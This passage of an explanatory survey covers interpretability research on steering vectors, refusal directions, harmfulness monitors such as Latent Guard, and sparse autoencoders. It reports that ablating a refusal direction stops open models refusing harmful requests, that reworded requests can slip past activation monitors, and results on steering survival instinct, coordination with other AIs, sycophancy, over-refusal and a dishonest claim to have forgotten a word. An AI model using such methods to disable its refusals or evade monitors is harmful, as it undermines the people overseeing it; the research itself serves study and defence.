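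Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, an open model that Meta had trained to follow instructions. They added each vector at every position after the user's prompt, at a single layer, and measured the average probability of the answer that matched the behaviour on 50 new questions. The results for the 13-billion-parameter model were:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
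|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Accepting changes to itself (corrigibility) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring a smaller reward now | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Most of the vectors clearly increased the target behaviour when added and reduced it when subtracted, but adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy. Steering could also add to the effect of an instruction. A system prompt, which gives the model general instructions before the conversation, raised corrigibility from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector as well raised it to 0.93. Prompting outperformed steering on AxBench, a later benchmark, so these results don't show that steering is better in general.

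The vectors also affected free-form answers, though less evenly. GPT-4 rated the 7-billion-parameter model's answers out of 10 for preferring immediate rewards. The average rating rose from 1.65 to 4.38 when the researchers added the vector and fell to 0.20 when they subtracted it. The refusal vector made almost no difference (4.62 with or without it, and 4.60 with it subtracted).

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether steering reduced general ability, using questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with only two answers to choose from. The unsteered model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. With steering, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, and they concluded that steering had no significant effect. But guessing would score 0.5, so subtracting the hallucination vector, which gave the lowest score, removed nearly half of the model's advantage over chance.

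### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), working with Anthropic, automated the extraction of a steering vector. The only input is the name of a character trait and a short description of it. They studied evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, mainly in two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The procedure is:

1. A language model reads the description and writes opposing system prompts, one set encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. It also writes questions likely to bring out the trait, and instructions for scoring the answers.
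2. The model under study answers the questions under both sets of system prompts.
3. Another language model scores the answers, and the researchers discard those that didn't follow the system prompt.
4. The researchers average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers and subtract the average for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it.

This produces one vector per layer, and the researchers keep the one that steers best. Unlike contrastive activation addition, the method uses activations from whole answers that the model wrote itself.

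A persona vector can also be used to monitor a model. Chen and colleagues projected the activation at the last token of the prompt onto the vector and found that the result predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait. Much of the predictive power came from distinguishing system prompts that encouraged the trait to different degrees. The relationship was weaker among prompts of the same type, so the method may miss subtle changes.

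The researchers also used the vectors to study fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning can give a model a trait its developers didn't intend. Some datasets in the study did this even though they contained only flawed answers in fields such as mathematics. During fine-tuning, the models' activations shifted along the persona vector, and models with larger shifts showed the trait more strongly. Subtracting the vector afterwards weakened the trait but could also harm the model's general ability.

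Their alternative, preventative steering, adds the vector for the unwanted trait *during* fine-tuning. An example shows how this could work. Suppose a model's activations have a projection of 1 on the sycophancy vector, and the training examples are most probable at a projection of 5. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until the projection reached 5. If the researchers add 4 units of the vector throughout training, the projection is already 5 without any change to the weights. When they stop adding the vector after training, the projection returns to 1.

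Preventative steering reduced the traits that models acquired during fine-tuning and preserved general ability better than steering afterwards. Its main limitation is that developers must know which trait to prevent. Projecting training examples onto persona vectors before fine-tuning can help flag risky data, but this also works only for traits that someone has thought to describe.

### Vectors for 512 concepts

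*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) covers a much larger set of concepts. It is the preprint of a study by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues that *Science* published in February 2026. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the researchers looked for 512 concepts in five classes: fears, areas of expertise, moods, favourite places and personas. The concepts included a fear of buttons, a fondness for Boston and the persona of mathematician Ada Lovelace.

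For each concept, the researchers trained a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) to tell apart activations from prompts with the concept and prompts without it. MIT News gives the example of 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 others. An RFM is a predictor that can be nonlinear, so it has no single list of weights to use as a direction. The researchers instead calculate its gradient g at each example, which is the direction in activation space that raises the prediction fastest. They then compute

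M = average of g gᵀ

and take the top eigenvector of M, which is the direction along which the prediction varies most. If the gradients at two examples are (2, 1) and (2, −1), M has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), and its top eigenvector is (1, 0). The second number affected the two predictions in opposite ways, so the concept vector leaves it out. The method is recursive because it uses M to reweight the activations, fits the predictor again and repeats.

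Adding the vector for "conspiracy theorist" made a model explain a famous Apollo 17 photograph of Earth as a conspiracy theorist would. The preprint reports that vectors also worked across human languages and that researchers could combine several of them. Predictors built on the concept representations detected hallucinations and toxic content more accurately than models that judged the output directly.

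The preprint also claims that newer, larger models were more steerable. Age and size change together in this comparison, so it doesn't show that size alone is responsible. Measured steerability also depends heavily on how researchers extract the vectors, as Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) found in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. Radhakrishnan also co-authored the *Science* study.

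They kept the same 512 concepts, the same RFM method and one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and varied only which token's activations they used. All the candidates were among the last four tokens of the prompt, which mark the start of the model's answer and are the same for every question. "First" and "third" here refer to their order:

| Concepts | First token | Third token, as in the *Science* study | Token chosen by attention |
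|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| All 512 | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

The percentages are the shares of concepts the researchers steered successfully. For the last column, they chose the token at each layer that attended most to the words introducing the concept. They then replaced the yes-or-no training labels with the amount of attention and steered only the layers where it was significantly high. The success rate rose to about 95%.

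Most of the fears that had seemed impossible to steer were therefore steerable. A failed vector is weak evidence that a model doesn't represent the concept. Using a fixed token also makes models difficult to compare, because the token may happen to suit one model better than another.

### Effects that vary or reverse

A steering vector can have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on some inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined this by applying contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets. For each question, they measured the logit difference between the target answer and the other answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a straight line to these values and called its slope the steerability. For example, if the logit difference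 is −1, 1 and 3 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the steerability is 2.

Every dataset had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, meaning that adding the vector made the target answer less likely on those questions. If four questions have slopes of 4, 3, −1 and −2, the average is 1, so the vector appears to work even though it backfires on two of them.

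Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was "A", others when it was "B", and steering toward "Yes" tended to work better than steering toward "No". Tan and colleagues had already balanced the letters and words in the data used to build the vectors, so balancing alone does not remove the problem. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

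Datasets whose vectors worked well on one model also tended to produce vectors that worked well on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the behaviour or the examples that define it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering is more likely to succeed when the training activations for the two kinds of answer separate clearly and when the individual differences between them point in nearly the same direction as their average. For example, the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with that average. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the average describes neither one well. Researchers can check for this problem before they steer the model.

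Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts, for example by adding an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the changed ones too, though on average less well. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for safety uses, because developers would often want to steer a model toward something it doesn't normally do.

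### Strength, side effects and random vectors

Raising α strengthens the effect up to a point, then degrades the text. When Turner and colleagues applied a wedding vector at a strength of 100, GPT-2 XL kept repeating in broken sentences that it was talking about its wedding. Panickssery and colleagues also found that high strengths reduced the quality of free-form answers, so they limited the range of α. Values of α alone can't be compared across studies, because doubling the length of v has the same effect as doubling α.

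Even at useful strengths, steering can make text worse. When Turner and colleagues used the love vector to make Llama 3 8B continue negative film reviews positively, the share of continuations with a positive tone rose from 41.7% to 66.9%. But a measure of how unnatural the text was, computed with another language model, rose from 6.1 to 15.2, and the continuations became less relevant to the review. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a positive ending to a hostile review is bound to read oddly.

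Narrower tests can miss such damage. The wedding vector had a negligible effect on GPT-2 XL's answers to general knowledge questions, and the model's predictions on text unrelated to weddings stayed about as good as before. Putting the word "weddings" in front of unrelated text made predictions noticeably worse. So the vector was more selective than that prompt, but these tests covered only one topic and didn't measure reasoning.

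A steering experiment also needs a control, because a large enough push in *any* direction will change a model's output. The usual control is a random vector of the same length, added at the same layer and positions. Without it, a general disruption of the model can be mistaken for steering. For example, subtracting the refusal vector from Llama 2 lowered the probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.56, but a disruption that made the model choose at random would also bring it close to 0.5. Disruption is a less likely explanation for the survival instinct result, because the probability of the answer showing that instinct rose from 0.35 to 0.63, which is past 0.5.

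Turner and colleagues compared their anger vector with random vectors of equal length. At a strength of 1, the random vectors had little visible effect on GPT-2 XL's text, even though they changed next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did across dozens of prompts. The anger vector's effect on tone therefore can't be due to a larger overall disturbance. When scaled to match the anger vector at a strength of 10, random vectors shifted the output noticeably, but the text remained about as coherent as before.

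The vectors also worked less consistently on another model, Llama 13B, where those for anger, harm and moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome failed at the same layers and strengths.

### Causing a behaviour and explaining it

If adding a direction reliably produces a behaviour and adding random vectors of the same length doesn't, the direction can cause that behaviour. Steering alone doesn't establish that models *use* information about the concept along such directions, although Turner and colleagues take its success as evidence that they do.

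Suppose a model's activation has two numbers, and the model writes about weddings when either exceeds 2. On ordinary text about weddings, the first number rises to 3 and the second stays at 0. Adding (0, 3) to the activation on an unrelated prompt makes the model write about weddings, so (0, 1) is a successful steering direction even though the model never uses it for that purpose on normal text. Makelov and colleagues found that patching a subspace can likewise change behaviour through a direction the model does not normally use.

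Strong steering may push activations far from any state the model reaches by itself. At a strength of 10, the anger vector was nearly ten times as long as the activation it was added to. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the next layer's input then came from the steering vector.

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also reports a mismatch between detecting and steering, like the one Bajwa and Poesio found in probe directions. It compares RFM vectors with directions learned by fine-tuning, using both to detect concepts in 11 tasks. The RFM vectors were reliable for both detection and steering, whereas the fine-tuned directions were mainly useful for steering.

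Showing that a model normally uses a direction takes further evidence. One check is whether activations on ordinary text have a larger projection onto the direction when the behaviour occurs. In an answer from Llama 2 that declined to help with hacking an Instagram account, Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations for "I cannot help" pointed toward the refusal vector, while those for the words describing the hack pointed away from it. A stronger test is to ablate the direction when the behaviour occurs without steering. In the wedding example, ablating (0, 1) would change nothing because the second number is already 0, while ablating (1, 0) would stop the model from writing about weddings. If ablating the direction stops the behaviour and ablating random directions doesn't, the model probably depends on that direction.

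## The refusal direction in chat models

Developers train chat models to carry out users' requests but decline harmful ones, a behaviour called refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested whether one direction in a model's activations controls this behaviour. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they added the direction to the activations on requests the model would normally carry out, and removed it on requests the model would normally refuse.

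### What the direction measures

The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, a calculation called a difference of means. Arditi and colleagues took the activations at the markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer, where the model has processed the whole request but has not started to reply. An activation's projection onto the direction therefore measures how much the model's state resembles its usual state after a harmful request.

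In the smallest Qwen model, activations just before the answer had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction when the request was harmful and a low one when it was harmless. Adding a piece of text that causes this model to answer harmful requests lowered their similarity to about the level of harmless requests, whereas random text of the same length left it high. The requests were still as harmful as before, which suggests that the direction tracks whether the model will refuse more closely than whether the request is harmful. This test covered only one model and one such text.

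### Adding and removing the direction

Adding the direction made the models refuse even harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses could strain the body. Removing the direction mostly stopped refusals in models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Safety training in open-weight models is therefore fragile, because anyone with the weights can change the activations.

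Arditi and colleagues note that the refusal vector found by Panickssery and colleagues changed refusal in multiple-choice questions but not in long answers. They describe their own result as an existence proof and caution that it may not hold for larger or proprietary models. They also leave open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger".

### Cones of refusal directions

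The two tests show that each model has at least one direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They counted a direction if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely and removing it stopped refusals of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones.

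"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" reports whole regions of refusal directions, called concept cones. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basis directions with no negative weights. If the basis directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8).

All the models had cones with up to five dimensions. To test a cone, the researchers sampled 256 directions from it and measured the effect of removing each one. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had weak effects, especially in small models, so there is no sharp limit at five.

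A cone with two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, but they need not correspond to different mechanisms. Even basis directions at right angles can depend on each other. Suppose layer 10 writes 3 units along direction A, and layer 20 reads this and writes 3 units along direction B. Removing A at layer 10 also removes B, because layer 20 has nothing to copy. Wollschläger and colleagues found a similar effect between the difference-of-means direction and another at right angles to it.

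They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, under which removing either direction must not change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer. They found several directions that met this condition and still affected refusal more than random directions did. Removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, which suggests that refusal relies on more than one mechanism.

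The search optimised all the directions toward the same sample answers, so it may have missed other mechanisms. It could also find directions that affect refusal when researchers intervene on them but that the model rarely uses by itself. The researchers showed that changing the input text could reduce one direction's presence in the activations, but they had optimised the text to do so. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) still describes the number of dimensions needed to steer refusal as unclear.

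### Different directions with the same effect

Models also decline harmless requests, such as questions that are incomplete or ask for something the model cannot do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

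Yet adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect. At higher strengths, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing context.

Different directions can have the same effect on refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first of three numbers in its activation is high, while the other two affect only the wording. The directions (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71) have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, but adding either one raises the first number by the same amount. Joad and colleagues found a similar structure when they used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features, with a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to a topic or style.

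Removing a direction was more selective than adding one. Without the direction for safety refusals, the model seldom refused harmful requests, but it still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories such as incomplete questions. One direction can therefore control a behaviour without being its whole mechanism. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also finds separate directions for refusals due to missing knowledge and to safety, and adding them affects the reason the model gives.

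In at least one small model, refusal directions also seem to control mainly how an answer begins. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied factual questions that Qwen3-1.7B answered wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know. He compared three directions, found by different methods and 50 to 81 degrees apart. Adding any of them made most of the wrong answers begin like a refusal, but only about a third of these became full refusals. Making the model start with the same words, without changing its activations, also produced full refusals about a third of the time.

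### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a difference of means between the two groups mixes harmfulness with refusal. Suppose the first number in an activation represents harmfulness and the second represents refusal. Harmful requests that the model refuses are at (1, 1), and harmless ones that it answers are at (0, 0), so the difference of means is (1, 1), or about (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. The projection onto this direction is about 0.71 both for a harmful request that the model answers, at (1, 0), and for a harmless one that it refuses, at (0, 1).

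In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues used these exceptional cases to separate harmfulness from refusal in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last marker before the answer.

At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer to the average for refused harmful requests than to the average for answered harmless ones. At the last marker, the activations grouped by whether the model would refuse, and the answered harmful requests were closer to the average for answered harmless ones. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. It can also refuse a request that it represents as harmless.

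The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

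Because both directions can cause refusal, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the directions would have different effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

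Later work supports the separation, but its evidence for the causal claim is mixed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's judgements. For Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% in the initial test but none in a follow-up that used random directions as a control. Of four models, two appeared to base refusal on harm specifically and one on broader moral content, while the basis in the fourth was unclear.

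The separation can also help explain why safety training works less well in some languages. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that in some languages with less training data, models often failed to refuse harmful requests even though they still represented them as harmful. Safety tests in English alone are therefore not enough.

### Refusal in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, so its refusal can also depend on this text. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger R1 model. Normally, it refused all 100 harmful requests in the test. The researchers steered it away from refusal and varied what happened to the chain of thought:

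| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written during steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from a steered run | 48% |

Steering was much less effective when the original reasoning stayed in place, so that text seems to have reinforced the refusal. When given reasoning from a steered run, the model also answered 48% of the requests without any steering. Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on both the activations and the chain of thought.

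A single direction still changed the outcome for 94% of requests when it could also influence the chain of thought. This is compatible with one direction controlling refusal, but much of the effect passes through the text the model writes. The comparison has no unsteered run without a chain of thought, so removing the reasoning could itself explain part of the rise from 39% to 70%. The experiments also cover only one small model and do not test which statements in its reasoning mattered.

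### Monitoring requests

If a model can represent a request as harmful while answering it, developers can monitor that representation. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, called Latent Guard, from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It flags a request if the activation at the request's last token is closer to those of the harmful examples than to those of the harmless ones, on average across layers. Like a probe, it doesn't need a second model.

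They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta, on requests that the chat models had handled wrongly. The table gives the percentage that each monitor classified correctly, with Latent Guard first:

| Requests | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmful, reworded to be persuasive | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
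| Harmless, but the model refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

Latent Guard did better in eight of the nine comparisons, but for another kind of disguised request on Qwen2, it caught only 53.5%, compared with 91.4% for Llama Guard 3. Persuasive wording sometimes made the chat model represent a harmful request as harmless, and a monitor that relies on this representation will then misclassify the request too. The figures cover only requests the chat models had handled incorrectly, so they don't show how often Latent Guard would raise false alarms on ordinary traffic.

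After the researchers fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests, its harmfulness scores for such requests hardly changed, so Latent Guard would still have flagged them. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) gives another reason to monitor harmfulness instead of refusal. When an attack is spread over several messages, harmfulness directions separate harmful from harmless conversations more consistently than refusal-related directions do.

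### Reducing needless refusals

Adding the refusal direction to every request makes a model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes two kinds of remedy: refining the direction and reducing its effect on harmless requests. Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation to find directions that improved this trade-off on XSTest, a benchmark with harmless requests that sound harmful. At any given rate of needless refusals, models refused more of the harmful requests with these directions than with the difference of means.

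Removing the general refusal direction is a poor way to reduce needless refusals. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that it reduces refusals of harmful requests more than it reduces needless ones. Steering adapted to each type of task eliminated the needless refusals and kept more of the justified ones.

The refusal direction can also help developers check steering vectors meant for other purposes. Suppose the refusal direction is (0, 1) and a vector for a friendlier tone is (2, −1). Adding this vector lowers the projection on the refusal direction by 1. Subtracting the overlap, (0, −1), leaves (2, 0), which changes the tone without that side effect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that removing such overlaps consistently reduced how much steering vectors changed the success rate of attacks.

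Developers could also train models to depend less on a single direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) proposes removing the refusal direction at random during safety training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. Recomputing the direction during training gave unstable results, so the researchers computed it once beforehand and report that this was enough to improve safety.

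## Sparse autoencoders from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, from a model's activations without labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of these directions, and researchers then try to work out what each one represents. They don't need to know which concept they are looking for in advance, as they do when they train a deception probe or compute a refusal direction.

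### Encoding and rebuilding an activation

For an activation x, an SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which turns x into a longer list of numbers, f. Each number is the strength of one latent, a unit in the SAE's hidden layer. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's direction (a column of W_dec) by the latent's strength and adds up the results. The biases b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. Anthropic's papers call latents "features", but a latent may not match anything the model itself represents.

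An SAE usually has many more latents than the activation has numbers, because superposition allows a model to store more features than it has dimensions. The three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, used earlier to explain superposition, also make a very small SAE:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If these directions are the columns of W_dec, W_enc is the transpose of W_dec, and both biases are zero, then the encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction.

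| Activation | Dot products | Latents after the ReLU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₁ = (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |

The SAE rebuilds the first activation exactly but the second at only half its size, because the overlapping directions lower each other's readings. This effect is called interference. No other choice of encoder weights and biases would correctly read both each direction alone and every pair in this example. An SAE therefore relies on sparse activity, with only a few features present at a time. Directions in real activations overlap less, so more latents can be active at once.

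### Training for accuracy and sparsity

Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce this loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ × (sum of the latents' strengths)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, called an L1 penalty, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. The strengths are measured with each direction scaled to length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer.

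Suppose an activation is (1, 1) and the dictionary includes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The SAE can use the first two directions at a strength of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ, or only the third at a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, which has a single active latent.

The loss does not measure whether a person can understand a latent. Researchers hope sparse latents will also be meaningful, but they have to check this separately.

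### Arabic script and DNA in a one-layer model

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The model was small enough for them to calculate each latent's effect on the logits almost directly. They used 8 billion MLP activations and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They focused on a dictionary with 4,096 latents, eight for each neuron.

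One latent responded to Arabic script. The researchers checked this by scoring how much more likely each token was in Arabic script than in the data as a whole. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. This share was 25% at the latent's weakest activations and 98% at activations above 5. The latent missed some Arabic text, including the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent was active.

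Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. SAE training doesn't use the model's output, so this is separate evidence that the model uses the direction. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone studying neurons one at a time would have missed the feature. A second transformer, trained from a different random starting point, had a matching latent whose activity correlated with the first latent's at 0.91.

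Bricken and colleagues compared a DNA latent with a rule that accepted only strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The rule and the latent had a correlation of 0.8, and the rule was wrong in most of the disagreements they examined. For example, it rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space, while the latent was active.

The researchers had picked these latents because they were easy to check. To assess more typical ones, one author rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored 412 ranges of activation strength from 162 latents and neurons, because a neuron can seem to have one meaning when a rater sees only its strongest activations. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not guess what the neuron represented. The researchers considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The gap is large, but it depends on one author's judgement.

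Some latents might reflect patterns in the text instead of anything the model had learned. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the model's weights and training another SAE on the resulting activations. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, and the researchers found no sensible explanations for the rest. The meaningful latents in the original model therefore depended on what it had learned.

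They also tested how much of the MLP's effect on the model's predictions the dictionary captured. Replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions worsened the predictions 21% as much as setting the activations to zero. With 131,072 latents, the figure fell to 5.5%.

### Up to 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet

It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was offering to the public at the time. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer:

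| Latents | Share that were dead | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11 |

A dead latent is one that never activates, measured here over 10 million tokens. The largest SAE therefore had only about 12 million latents in use. In the one-layer study, Bricken and colleagues had reduced the number of dead latents by regularly resetting them to match activations that the SAE reconstructed badly.

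On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token. Few latents simply copied a neuron. Templeton and colleagues sampled latents from the smallest SAE and found that 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it occurred in the training data. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion latents in use to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. They thought finding all the model's features with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

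A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent and clamping

One latent in the largest SAE was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also activated more weakly on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. The latent responded to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

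Templeton and colleagues tested the latent's effect by clamping it, which means holding it at a chosen value whatever the input. At every token position, they did the following:

1. Run the SAE on the activation and store the part that it fails to reconstruct.
2. Set the chosen latent to the fixed value and compute a new reconstruction.
3. Add the stored part back and pass the result to the later layers.

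If a latent has direction d and strength f, clamping it to c adds (c − f)d to the activation. For a latent with a maximum strength of 4, clamping to ten times the maximum adds 40d where the latent is inactive and 36d where it is at 4. A steering vector with a fixed strength would add the same amount in both cases.

When the researchers clamped the latent to ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They usually had to set a latent beyond its normal range to get interesting results, perhaps because related latents are normally active together and the researchers changed only one. At about 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated endlessly. Like strong steering vectors, these experiments put the model in states that ordinary text may never produce.

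A latent for errors in code provides a more specific test. When the researchers clamped it to three times its maximum activation, the model predicted an error message for a correct program. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum and gave the model a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have produced without the bug. General disruption is unlikely to cause such specific and opposite changes, although the negative value is one the latent never takes in normal use, because of the ReLU.

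*Scaling Monosemanticity* also describes an experiment in which Claude was asked to forget a word. Claude normally claimed to have forgotten it, which it cannot do. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the answer, and clamping it to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget it. The experiment used a single prompt, so it doesn't show that the latent would detect or correct dishonesty in general.

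### How a latent gets its label

An SAE gives each latent a number and a direction but no description. To describe a latent, researchers first collect the texts on which it is most active, ideally with some on which it is only weakly active. A person or a language model then reads the texts and writes a short description, such as "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge".

A language model can also score the explanation. In the one-layer study, Claude used each explanation to predict how active the latent would be on unseen tokens. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations over 540 tokens. Bricken and colleagues also had Claude use the explanations to judge whether a latent would make a given token more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

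*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler test on SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. A language model read passages that activated a latent and passages that did not, then wrote an explanation of the latent. It then received the explanation with a shuffled list of passages and had to identify the ones that activated the latent. Latents that were active less often tended to score higher.

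A wrong label can still get a high score. For example, a latent might respond only to the Golden Gate Bridge but be labeled "San Francisco". If the inactive passages are random web text, hardly any will mention San Francisco, so the label will correctly distinguish active from inactive passages almost every time. The test would expose the mistake only if it included passages about other parts of the city.

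Templeton and colleagues used such contrasting examples to interpret the code-error latent. They first noticed it on a variable misspelled as "rihgt", which suggested a latent for typing mistakes. But it did not respond to the same misspelling in ordinary English, so that label would have been too broad. It also responded to code that divided by zero, which the label would have left out.

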